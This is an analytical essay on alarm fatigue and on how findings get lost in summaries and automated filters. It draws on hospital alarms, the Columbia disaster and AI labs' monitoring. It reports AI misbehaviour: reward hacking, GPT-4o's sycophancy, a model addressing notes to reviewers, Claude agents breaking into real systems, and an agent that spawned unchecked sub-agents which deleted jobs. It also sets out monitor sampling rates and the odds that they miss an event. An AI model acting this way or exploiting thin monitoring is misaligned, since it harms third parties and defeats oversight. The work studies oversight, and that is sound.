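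Many plants have had trouble meeting these limits. In Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), about a third of 37 operator consoles met the average limit in normal operation, and roughly another quarter had one to two alarms in ten minutes. The limit for the first ten minutes after a major upset was harder to meet. This is a serious weakness because, as the IChemE Safety Centre points out, operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable.

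The limits are engineering judgements about what one person can handle, and meeting them does not prove that a plant will have fewer accidents. The same numbers would not suit AI labs, where reading one transcript may take five minutes or an hour, but labs could measure workload in the same way. A weekly total of flags would not show that one reviewer received half of them on a single day.

Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre guidance also recommends that an existing plant start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily. If the plant still misses its targets after fixing those, it should review the whole list. According to the guidance, poor figures in normal operation lead to distrust, because operators who see too many irrelevant alarms stop believing them and habitually ignore them.

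### Whether fewer alarms means missing true ones

Cutting alerts may remove some true ones. Boston Medical Center tested a large cut in a six-week trial on a general cardiology unit. ECRI, which evaluates medical devices and patient safety practices, describes the trial in *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*. Audible alarms from heart monitors fell by 89%, from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000.

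Most of the noise had come from low-level warnings. When a patient's heart rate went outside its limits, an alarm sounded until the rate returned to normal, then reset itself. Nurses were reluctant to leave other patients for an alarm that often came from a bad reading. They expected that it would stop by itself or that a free colleague would answer it. Nobody dealt with the cause, so the same alarms kept coming back.

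The hospital decided that every audible alarm should require immediate action. It turned some warnings into silent on-screen messages and raised others to the highest alarm level. A nurse who heard a highest-level alarm had to check it immediately and either treat the patient or adjust the limits to suit that patient's normal heart rate. Changing the limits required a second nurse's agreement and, later, a doctor's order. Making these alarms more urgent helped reduce their number because each response removed a cause of future alarms. Staff also replaced the electrodes on patients' skin every 24 hours to reduce bad readings.

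These changes carry different risks of losing true alarms. Fresh electrodes remove false alarms without hiding true ones, which raises the whole ROC curve. Wider limits move the monitor along the same curve, so they reduce false alarms at the risk of missing true ones. The hospital lowered the limit for a slow heartbeat from 50 beats a minute to 45 and raised the limit for a fast one from 120 to 130, so a patient at 47 no longer set off an alarm. Doctors judged that this would not endanger patients, but the objection applies directly to this part of the trial.

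ECRI reports that the trial had no negative impact on patient safety, but gives no figures. A six-week trial on one unit is also too short to detect a rare harm. If a unit normally missed one serious event a year and that rate tripled, there would still be a 71% chance that it missed none in six weeks.

The evidence that staff responded better is also thin. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, James Piepenbrink, the hospital's director of clinical engineering, says that staff responded more to the remaining alarms and were "keenly listening" for them. His remark is an observation rather than a measurement, and he had helped run the project and submitted it for an award. The hospital was convinced enough to extend the approach to nine other units.

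A smaller cut in alarms at an intensive care unit did not reduce nurses' alarm fatigue. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that new default settings reduced the targeted alarms by 24% and that nurses also received training in alarm management. Their attitudes to alarms and alarm-related practices did not improve either. Some of the new settings were stricter than before, and alarms for extra heartbeats rose by 65%. The overall reduction was much smaller than Boston's, and the unit may not have changed what nurses had to do when an alarm sounded. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will regain trust as soon as the number of alarms falls.

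Response rates can also give a false impression of success. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital retired irrelevant alerts, so the share of alerts they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. But suppose the pharmacists had been accepting 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept 7 of 50, or 14%, without having changed their behaviour.

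A better test of a cut in alerts is how many true alerts people act on. Suppose staff receive 20 true alerts a week and act on half of them. If a cut removes 2 of the 20, staff must act on more than 10 of the remaining 18, or about 56%, for the cut to help. In general, a cut that removes a fraction x of the true alerts must multiply the response rate by more than 1 / (1 − x). A cut that removes mostly false alerts and duplicates therefore requires a smaller improvement than one that removes true alerts as readily as false ones.

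The Boston trial makes it plausible that a hospital can pass this test, but neither it nor the intensive care study measured the two numbers needed. *A Bundled Approach to Reducing Nuisance Telemetry Alarms*, a study at Cleveland Clinic, had the comparison group that the Boston trial lacked. One 34-bed unit used new alarm practices while another kept its usual ones. But the study was designed to compare rates of nuisance alarms, so it provides little evidence about true alarms that nobody answered.

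Keeping every alert can also lead staff to miss real cases. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a recent review, covers 48 studies of alerting. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patant was getting worse, and some, worn out by earlier experience, deliberately switched alarms off. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. But once a nurse switches an alarm off, it misses every true case, including those that any reasonable threshold would have caught.

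### Anthropic's dismissed flags

Anthropic had signs of both problems in the spring of 2026, when it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them and reviewers were wrongly dismissing some correct flags. It had begun building monitoring tools around the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it did not detect until late in training. By that spring, its monitoring had grown from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training runs, which gave human reviewers more to read.

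The month-long freeze in April eased the overload by stopping new changes from adding to the work. Hospitals can rarely do this, because they cannot stop admitting patients while they fix their alarms. The freeze also dealt with the sources of the flags, since the flagged environments, over 10% of those in use, went back into use only after they were repaired. Anthropic also introduced a common specification for environments and rewards, partly because misconfigured software had accidentally caused some runs to train on a model's private reasoning.

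The episode shows that a defect can remain after a correct warning reaches a person, but it does not establish that fatigue was the reason. The reviewers may have been rushed, stopped trusting the monitors, had vague criteria, or disagreed with the monitors about what counts as cheating in an ambiguous task. Anthropic does not give the reviewers' workload or the time they spent on each flag.

The share of flagged environments gives a slight reason to doubt that a long record of false alarms was to blame. Suppose 10% of environments were faulty, and a monitor caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. Nearly half of its flags would be correct, a far higher share than for the hypothetical monitors searching for 1 serious run in 10,000. Reviewers would have had little reason to dismiss its flags by habit. But the real monitors may have been much less accurate.

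Anthropic could test these explanations for wrongful dismissals with records that a review system can easily keep. If overload was the cause, the dismissals should cluster in the weeks with the longest queues and among flags that reviewers closed quickly. If distrust was the cause, they should cluster among flags from the monitors with the worst track records, regardless of queue length. If the criteria were at fault, two reviewers who judged the same flag independently and without hurry would often disagree.

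The answer affects how much Anthropic's current changes are likely to help. Tighter criteria for dismissing a flag would help most if reviewers had been unsure what counted as a fault. Like Boston's requirement for a second nurse, they also make it harder to silence a warning casually, but they would do little for a team that is short of time. Working with environment owners to make flags more precise addresses distrust, and also reduces the load if it removes false alarms. Anthropic has a strong reason to find out which change it needs most, because it suspects that the remaining flaws in its environments may have contributed to the incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems.

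## What is lost when findings are summarised

The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct flags could at least look at the environments themselves, but people higher up in a company rarely can, so they read someone else's account of the evidence. A committee deciding whether to launch a model may get one page about it after thousands of tests.

### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

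In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. It is easy to recognise in ordinary reports.

Suppose an engineer reads 40 transcripts in which a model may have tried to get around a restriction. She judges that 3 are clear attempts, 12 are ambiguous and 25 are harmless. She writes "a few attempts to bypass restrictions, low severity". Her manager combines eight such reports and writes "no major problems with restrictions". Neither has written anything false, but the executive who reads the manager's line cannot know that a stricter reader would have counted 15 attempts instead of 3, and can only decide how far to trust the manager.

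The statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem in the early 1950s that bears on what the reader of a summary loses. If someone can produce a summary from a set of data, using no other knowledge of the case, then no decision-maker can do better with the summary than with the data, whatever the decision and whatever is at stake. This is because anyone who holds the data could write the summary herself and then do whatever she would have done after reading it. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one source of information serves every possible decision-maker at least as well as another, then somebody could produce the poorer source from the better one by discarding or blurring part of it.

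How much a summary loses depends on what the reader has to decide. When Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer", a count of those notes might have been enough for someone deciding whether to roll back the training run. It would have been almost useless to the owners of the training environments, who needed to know which tasks had led to the habit. If a lab writes one summary for both readers, it will probably leave out something one of them needs.

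Blackwell's result assumes that reading takes no time. If a model has 5,000 test transcripts and each takes a minute to read, one person needs 83 hours to read them all, and a committee of six needs 500 hours between them. Giving busy people the full record can therefore leave them worse off than giving them a short summary. Suppose 40 of the transcripts show a serious failure, and a committee member with an hour reads 60 at random. She has about a 62% chance of seeing none of the failures, whereas a competent one-page summary would have described them.

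### How an average hides a failure

That page has to contain the right numbers. Suppose the 5,000 tests cover 50 kinds of harmful request, with 100 tests of each, and a model passes a test by refusing. The new model passes all 100 tests in 49 of the categories but only 60 in the other, so it scores 99.2% overall. If the previous model passed 99 tests in every category, it scored 99.0%, and a reader who sees only the totals will think the new model is safer. Yet someone who wants help with the weak category now gets it 40% of the time, up from 1%.

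A failure in one category lowers the average score by the size of the failure divided by the number of categories, so a 40-point failure in one of 50 categories lowers it by only 0.8 points. Testing more categories makes the failure even harder to see in the average. If the lab covered 500 categories and the model scored 100% in all the others, the same failure would leave an average of 99.92%.

The 0.8% average is the share of harmful requests that would succeed if users made all 50 kinds of request equally often and all were equally harmful. But people who mean harm do not choose their requests at random, and once they find the weak category they will keep using it. Averaging severity ratings has a similar fault, since one critical finding among 99 trivial ones barely changes the mean.

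A table with a row for each category would expose the failure and take perhaps a minute to read. But each row is itself an average, so it can still hide something. If the weak category had 100 tests, half in English and half in another language, a score of 60 might mean that the model passed all 50 English tests and only 10 of the others. Whoever writes the summary has to look for such splits, which takes time and some idea of where to look.

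### When the author wants to launch

Findings can also be lost because the people summarising them have a reason to play them down. A team that has worked on a model for months usually wants to release it, and the same team may also rate how serious the model's problems are.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of conflict. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not chooses a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

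In the standard example, severity s runs from 0 to 1 and every value is equally likely. The decision-maker wants the response y to equal the true severity. The launch team wants it to be lower than s by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between y and its preferred response, which is (y − s)² for the decision-maker and (y − (s − b))² for the team.

With a bias of 0.05, or 5 points on a scale of 100, exact reports become unreliable. A team with a problem of severity 60 would report 55 to get the response it wants. Once readers notice, they add 5 to every report, so the team reports 50 instead, and so on. Broad grades can remain reliable because moving down a grade changes the response by much more than the team would like. If "medium" brings a response of 70 and "low" brings 27, a team that wants 55 may prefer to report "medium" because 70 is closer to 55.

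The number of grades that can survive follows from the cases on the border between two grades. A team whose problem lies exactly on the border must be indifferent between them, or teams just to one side of it would switch. The decision-maker responds to each grade with the midpoint of its range. The team's preferred response, b below the border, must therefore be equally far from the two midpoints, and this happens only if the lower grade covers a range 4b wider than the grade above it. If there are N grades and the narrowest has width w, their widths add up to

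N × w + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w has to be greater than zero, N can be no larger than the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b at 0.05, three grades give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the team can communicate at most three. On a scale of 100 they look like this:

| Grade | True severity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 53 | 27 |
| Medium | 53 to 87 | 70 |
| High | 87 to 100 | 93 |

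A bias of 1 point allows at most seven grades, and a bias of 10 points allows at most two. At 25 points or more, the ratings carry no information. There are also equilibria with fewer grades, including one in which readers ignore the ratings because they expect them to be meaningless.

A lab that gives a launch team a ten-point severity form will therefore not get ten distinct levels of information unless the team's bias is below about 0.6 points in 100. The table also suggests that an independent check of some "low" ratings would be more useful than a second look at the "high" ones. A "high" rating covers a narrow range, and readers can believe it because the team would rather not have given it. A "low" rating covers more than half the scale, so a problem of severity 50 gets the same rating as a trivial one and about half the response it deserves.

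Having people with no stake in the launch date fill in the form would reduce the bias, though they may know less about the model. A safety team that always wants a stronger response than the decision-maker does is also biased. The pattern in the table then reverses, and "high" becomes the vague grade.

Real teams are probably more informative than this model predicts, because the model includes no penalty for lying. Engineers may dislike misleading their colleagues, or worry about being found out later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Crawford and Sobel approach with an older one, developed by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Withholding then tends to fail. A team with reassuring evidence will show it, so readers assume the worst about a team that shows nothing, and even teams with mediocre evidence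 have a reason to show theirs. The argument works only if readers know that the evidence exists and are able to check it, which they cannot do from a severity grade alone.

### The foam strike on Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot air entered through the damage and the wing failed, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs what engineers at NASA and its contractors knew between the foam strike and the shuttle's return, and what happened to that information as it was passed to managers.

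Much of the uncertainty was lost before anyone wrote a slide. An engineer estimated the damage with Crater, a program that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Boeing had tested Crater on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. The engineer had used the program only twice before and had doubts about applying it here. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. His colleagues on the Debris Assessment Team, formed by NASA and its contractors to study the strike, discounted this result because Crater had exaggerated the damage from small projectiles and did not account for the tiles' dense lower layer. Both reasons were sensible for small debris, but nobody had tested whether they applied to a piece this large.

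The foam had in fact struck the front edge of the wing, which was made of carbon panels instead of tiles. For these panels, the team had a formula based on ice tests, which predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam would have hit the panels at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and judged that it would not get through. Some were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

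On 24 January, the team's findings went through several versions in about two hours:

| Version | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing to the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, 7:00 | 40 minutes with slides. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and were using Crater far outside its test data |
| That manager's spoken report to the Mission Management Team, 8:00 | About three minutes, without the slides. One sentence on uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact |
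| Entry in the control-room log, 8:59 | Apparently no danger to the flight, but probably some tiles to repair |
| Official minutes of the 8:00 meeting | No mention of the foam |

The manager, Don McCormack, told the meeting that there was "a lot of uncertainty", but he left out the 400-fold gap and introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool", which gave listeners a reason to trust the result. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, then asked several times whether the only concern was repairs after landing, and he agreed that it was.

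The engineers had found no danger to the flight, as McCormack reported. But they had concluded only that a limited analysis did not show a danger, while the managers heard that the analysis had shown there was none. Two days later Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, wrote to McCormack that Ham had probably got the impression that all the work was finished, when one serious case had still been open. McCormack corrected that at the next meeting, but his correction did not cover Crater's limits. By then the team had finished the open case and found no danger there either.

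Edward Tufte of Yale University, an expert on presenting information, analysed one of the engineers' slides, and the board printed his analysis. The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A hurried reader would take this to mean that the damage estimate was on the safe side, but "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models. Tufte proposed a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". The slide arranged 11 short sentences on six levels. At the very bottom, it compared the volume of the foam, which the team then overestimated at 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches of the test projectiles. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

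Photographs could have replaced some of the guesswork, and staff made three separate requests for military images of the wing. NASA cancelled the Defense Department's preparations within 90 minutes of asking for them. Ham had asked several colleagues, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they said no. Rocha had explained in an e-mail to his own managers that, without better images, the answers might range from "acceptable" to "horrible", with no way to narrow them down. By the time the matter reached Ham, that reason was missing and only a question about official requirements remained.

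The team also wasn't told the reasons for the refusal. Team members heard that the shuttle programme did not want images and took this as a final answer to their own request, although it was partly a response to somebody else's. They tried to establish a "mandatory" need for the images but could not do so without the images themselves. They considered a slide saying that they still wanted them, then dropped the idea. The briefing on 24 January therefore left out a practical way to reduce the uncertainty, which was what a decision-maker could have used most.

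Older summaries had already shaped what the managers expected. Two missions earlier, foam from the same part of the tank had dented the cover of an electronics box on one of the booster rockets. At the next readiness review, officials insisted on calling foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight" problem, to make clear that some danger remained. Yet according to the board, managers went into Columbia's flight believing that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue, and this review had strengthened that belief. Ham reread the argument for flying after the earlier strike and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". People were still using the "not a safety-of-flight" label as evidence, even though the reasoning behind it was weak.

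It is hard to know how much a better summary would have changed. A tile expert they trusted had been telling managers from early on that the damage was minor, and Ham had remarked on 21 January that not much could be done about it. If she had been right, more information would have had little value for that flight, but the management team had not investigated what could be done. It is also unclear whether the slide directly misled the people in charge, since McCormack did not show the slides at their meeting. Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* points out that this board and a later NASA review group both concluded that technical reports are better than slides for engineering. Their members were good judges because they had seen many NASA slides, but they did not test whether managers decide better with one format than the other. The three-minute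 version would have left out the 400-fold gap whether McCormack had first read about it on a slide or in a report.

### The "slightly off" update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, a warning reached the people at OpenAI who decided on a launch, but it contained too little detail to outweigh the numbers presented with it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from those days, including one in which the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

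Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations had generally looked good, as had the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company chose the good results over the testers' impressions because users seemed to like the model.

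The phrase "slightly off" is an extreme case of uncertainty absorption. The testers had spent considerable time with the model, but the published account includes only those two words of what they observed. OpenAI does not say whether the decision-makers also saw the conversations that had made the testers uneasy. Seeing a few of those conversations alongside the A/B results might have helped someone name the problem.

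The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test measured those same ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such measures whether or not it gives good advice, so the favourable result did little to show whether the model was better or just more flattering.

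The arithmetic applied earlier to clues in a transcript also works here, using invented numbers. Suppose 1 update in 10 has a serious behavioural flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 15% of sound ones. Their unease then multiplies the odds of a flaw by 4. Suppose also that the A/B test comes out well for 80% of sound updates and 90% of flawed ones, because users like flattery. A good result then slightly raises the odds of a flaw. If testers are uneasy and the A/B test comes out well, the chance that the update is flawed is about one in three, which is surely enough to justify a few more days of testing.

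OpenAI's choice may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. If the testers felt uneasy about most updates, including the sound ones, their unease would be weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year but does not report how often testers had raised doubts about them. A lab could measure how reliable its testers' instincts are by recording their doubts before each launch and checking later whether the model had a problem.

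The company changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

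In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The brief's open questions included who had approved the update and what threshold it had to meet. The following month, OpenAI included sycophancy results in GPT-5's system card, the safety document that accompanies a major release. This filled the gap in measurement, but it is harder for outsiders to judge how much weight OpenAI now gives a tester's unease against a good A/B test, because a published score does not show this.

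### Summaries written by language models

A lab with more findings than its staff can summarise has a reason to let a language model write the summaries. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models described the results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

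Small changes in wording can make a summary claim more than the finding supports. "The treatment helped patients in this trial" becomes "the treatment helps patients". At an AI lab, "the monitor caught 19 of 20 staged attempts at sabotage in coding tasks" might become "the monitor catches sabotage". The shorter sentence leaves out that the attempts were staged and all involved coding. It also leaves out the sample size, and with only 20 attempts, the monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 25%.

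These figures may not hold for a lab's summaries today, because companies have since replaced the models in the study and a scientific paper is a different kind of text from a log of a model's actions. However, newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so a newer model is not necessarily more careful.

People overgeneralise too, but a lab has many of them and their habits differ. If one model summarises every finding, the same habit affects every report, and readers will not notice it by comparing reports. But a lab that discovers the habit can try to correct it everywhere at once with a new prompt.

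Omissions are harder to catch than exaggerations. A reader who doubts a claim in a summary can check it against the transcript, but has no reason to look up something the summary never mentions. To measure omissions, a lab could take a sample of findings and have some reviewers decide what to do using the full record, and others using only the machine-written summary. Blackwell's theorem is a reason to compare their decisions rather than judge how well the summary reads. If the two groups often disagree, but two groups with the full record rarely do, the summaries are leaving out something that matters.

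### Better formats and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to link to the raw cases, so that readers can check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. A few checks may be enough to keep authors careful. If a reader opens the evidence behind 1 report in 10 at random, and a team slants 20 reports in a row, there is an 88% chance that she will open the evidence behind at least one of them. The author should not choose which cases to link. During Columbia's flight, the engineer Bob Daugherty simulated landings with two flat tyres. His favourable results went to a wide group of engineers, while the most unfavourable went only to his managers and a few others. Linking the worst case and several chosen at random would prevent this kind of selection. Transcripts can contain users' private conversations or instructions for causing harm, so a lab has to remove personal details first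 and limit who may open them.

Reporting the worst category next to the average would have exposed the model that passed only 60 tests out of 100. It also produces false alarms, because some category always comes last. If all 50 categories had a true pass rate of 99%, there would still be about a 60% chance that at least one scored 96 or lower by luck. A lab can check for this by running another 100 tests on the lowest-scoring category. If the low score was bad luck, the category will usually score higher on the retest, but a category with a true pass rate near 60% will score low again. The retest takes 100 more runs and adds perhaps a day's delay, which is less disruptive than a rollback.

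Authors can also state how confident they are. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts should tell decision-makers candidly what they do and do not know. One of its examples comes from Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, whose office judged in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. If they had stated the odds as numbers, they would have discovered the disagreement before the report went out.

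A numerical estimate can be more precise than the evidence supports. To check whether events it rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, a lab needs dozens of such estimates, and serious launches are too rare to provide them quickly. For a new kind of failure, it may be more useful to state how far the case lies from anything the lab has tested. "Tested up to 3 cubic inches, foam about 1,200" requires no estimate of probability and would have fitted into McCormack's three minutes. A lab might similarly report that its longest test of a model lasted an hour and that customers will run the model for days.

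The summary could reserve two or three lines for the strongest disagreement with its conclusion, in the dissenter's own words. Decision-makers would then see doubts like those that the engineer with the 12 ambiguous transcripts kept to herself. At the meeting on 24 January, nobody asked for minority views about the foam or offered any, and members of the Debris Assessment Team later told the board that they had feared ridicule if they spoke up. Including these lines in every summary makes objecting more normal, and a lab could let people use them anonymously.

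If every summary carries an objection, readers will learn to skip the objections, as nurses learned to ignore alarms that usually meant nothing. Staff may also hesitate to put doubts in writing that a court or a journalist could later read. To keep readers from skipping objections, it would help to leave the space for objections blank when nobody disagrees, and to ask dissenters to name something that could settle the matter, such as another day of tests on long conversations. Rocha did this when he requested photographs, and a manager could have acted on his request without first deciding whether he was right about the wing.

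## Automated filters and how to measure what they miss

No person sees most of what an AI lab's models do. Automated filters pick out the small part that people will read, and whatever the filters discard never reaches a summary or a committee. This problem comes earlier than the one at the Columbia meetings, where everyone knew that foam had hit the wing and disagreed only about what it meant. A lab has to find out what a filter discards to learn how well the filter works.

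### How a layered filter works

A layered filter sends cases through a cheap check, then a stronger model, then people, as in Anthropic's 2024 plan. Each layer is more thorough and expensive than the one before, but handles fewer cases. A lab that cannot check everything must also choose which activity to sample.

Suppose a lab's models complete 1,000,000 runs a week, 100 of them serious. The lab samples one run in five, or 200,000 runs, of which about 20 are serious. The first check flags about 4,000 of the sampled runs, including 18 (90%) of the serious ones. The stronger model then passes 100 of the flagged runs to human reviewers, including about 14 (80%) of the remaining 18 serious ones. The reviewers recognise 90% of those 14, so the lab finds about 13 of the week's 100 serious runs.

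The layers save money. If the cheap check costs a tenth of a cent per run, the stronger model 10 cents and a human reader $50, the chain costs about $5,600 a week. Running the stronger model on the entire sample would cost $20,000, and having people read it all would cost $10 million.

The overall recall is the coverage, meaning the share of serious cases that enter the filter, multiplied by the recall of each stage:

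0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 13%.

A stage's recall here means its recall on the serious cases that reach it. A lab that tests each stage separately, on all kinds of cases, may get a different product when it multiplies the recalls. Cases that pass the first check are probably more obvious, so the stronger model may do better on them than it did when tested separately.

This lab misses 87 serious runs, 80 of them because they were never sampled for a model to read. Even if all three later stages were perfect, it would find only 20. Doubling the sample without improving those stages would raise the number found from 13 to 26, but people would have to read 200 runs instead of 100. If they have no time for the extra runs, the gain disappears, as it did for the team with the loose threshold.

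Sampling can measure common behaviour accurately but will usually miss rare events. Suppose a lab reads 0.2% of 10 million interactions, which is 20,000. If its model ignores an instruction in 1% of interactions, the sample will contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate closely. But if only one interaction contains an attempt at sabotage, the sample has a 99.8% chance of missing it.

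A lab is more likely to catch serious cases if it samples most heavily where it expects the most harm. Suppose it can read 100,000 items. Agents with access to sensitive systems produce 100,000 items, 10 of them serious, and everything else produces 10 million items, also with 10 serious ones. If the lab reads everything from the agents, it reads 10 serious cases. If it instead picks 100,000 items at random from the whole set, it reads 0.2 on average. The lab may be wrong about where harm will occur, which is a reason to sample every area at least a little.

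Some harm appears only across a series of requests that each look harmless. To detect it, Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation, which it used to monitor for abuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can see patterns of use. This extends what a filter can detect, but details can be lost at either stage of summarising.

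### What Anthropic's monitors read

Offline monitoring means reviewing a model's actions after it has taken them, instead of stopping them as they happen. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research group GovAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published information about how they do this for models used internally.

Anthropic gave its sampling rates in the Risk Report it published on 14 August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that document, reproduces them. Two monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, read different parts of the company's internal traffic. In the table, an agent is a model that works through a task in steps, and a tool call is its request to run a command or program. Extended thinking is reasoning that the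 model writes out before it answers. The last two columns, which are not Anthropic's, assume that a monitor recognises 80% of the serious events it reads.

| Internal traffic | Monitor and what it reads | Share sampled | Chance of flagging one event | Events needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking output from common agent software | Opus 4.6, output only | All | 80% | 1 |
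| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% | 20% | 4 |
| Extended-thinking output with signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, output only | 5% | 4% | 17 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% | 0.16% | 433 |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.016% | 4,332 |

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of flagging one event is 0.002 × 0.8, or 0.16%. The chance of missing all of n separate events is (1 − 0.0016)^n, which falls below one half at 433 events. These figures cover only the first stage. A second stage removes false positives and sends about 50 trajectories (records of a model's successive actions) a week to researchers, who read them by hand. The true chance that a person sees an event is therefore lower where the second stage drops real cases, and higher where the two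 monitors overlap.

A monitor that samples actions separately also has more chances to catch a long incident than a single event. In one of its July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company for about 150 actions, and Anthropic later found that its offline monitor flagged about half of them. If the monitor had sampled each action separately at a rate of 0.2%, it would have had about a 14% chance of flagging at least one. At 25%, it would almost certainly have flagged one. But if a monitor samples whole runs, the length of an attack doesn't affect the chance that the run is sampled.

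According to the commentary, all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is doubtful, because the main reason given in the commentary for the higher rating is testing by the UK AI Security Institute, an outside body.

The sampling rates also matter for one of the Risk Report's arguments. As paraphrased in thezvi's critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan many times before it succeeded once, so the company would catch it at least once. This is persuasive for traffic that a monitor reads in full. But if a model thought about such a plan in 100 separate interactions sampled at 0.2%, a monitor with 80% recall would have only a 15% chance of flagging any of them.

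Some activity was not monitored at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging this employee's AI use nor monitoring it offline. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record of the event.

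Anthropic also let an outsider, a METR employee, spend three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The employee found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other uses of its advanced agents inside the company. This closes some gaps in coverage, but an area counts as covered even if a monitor reads only one item in 5,000. Outsiders would need the new sampling rates to work out how much the chance of detection has risen.

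### Searching old transcripts

A lab can also search its records for incidents that its monitors missed. Anthropic began such a search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into real systems, the earliest in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

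The incidents took a day to find once somebody looked, so the three-month delay had little to do with how well they were hidden. thezvi argues that a company that searched only after a rival's disclosure should be less confident that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. He mistakenly assumes that all 141,006 runs had open internet access, but his objection does not depend on how many did.

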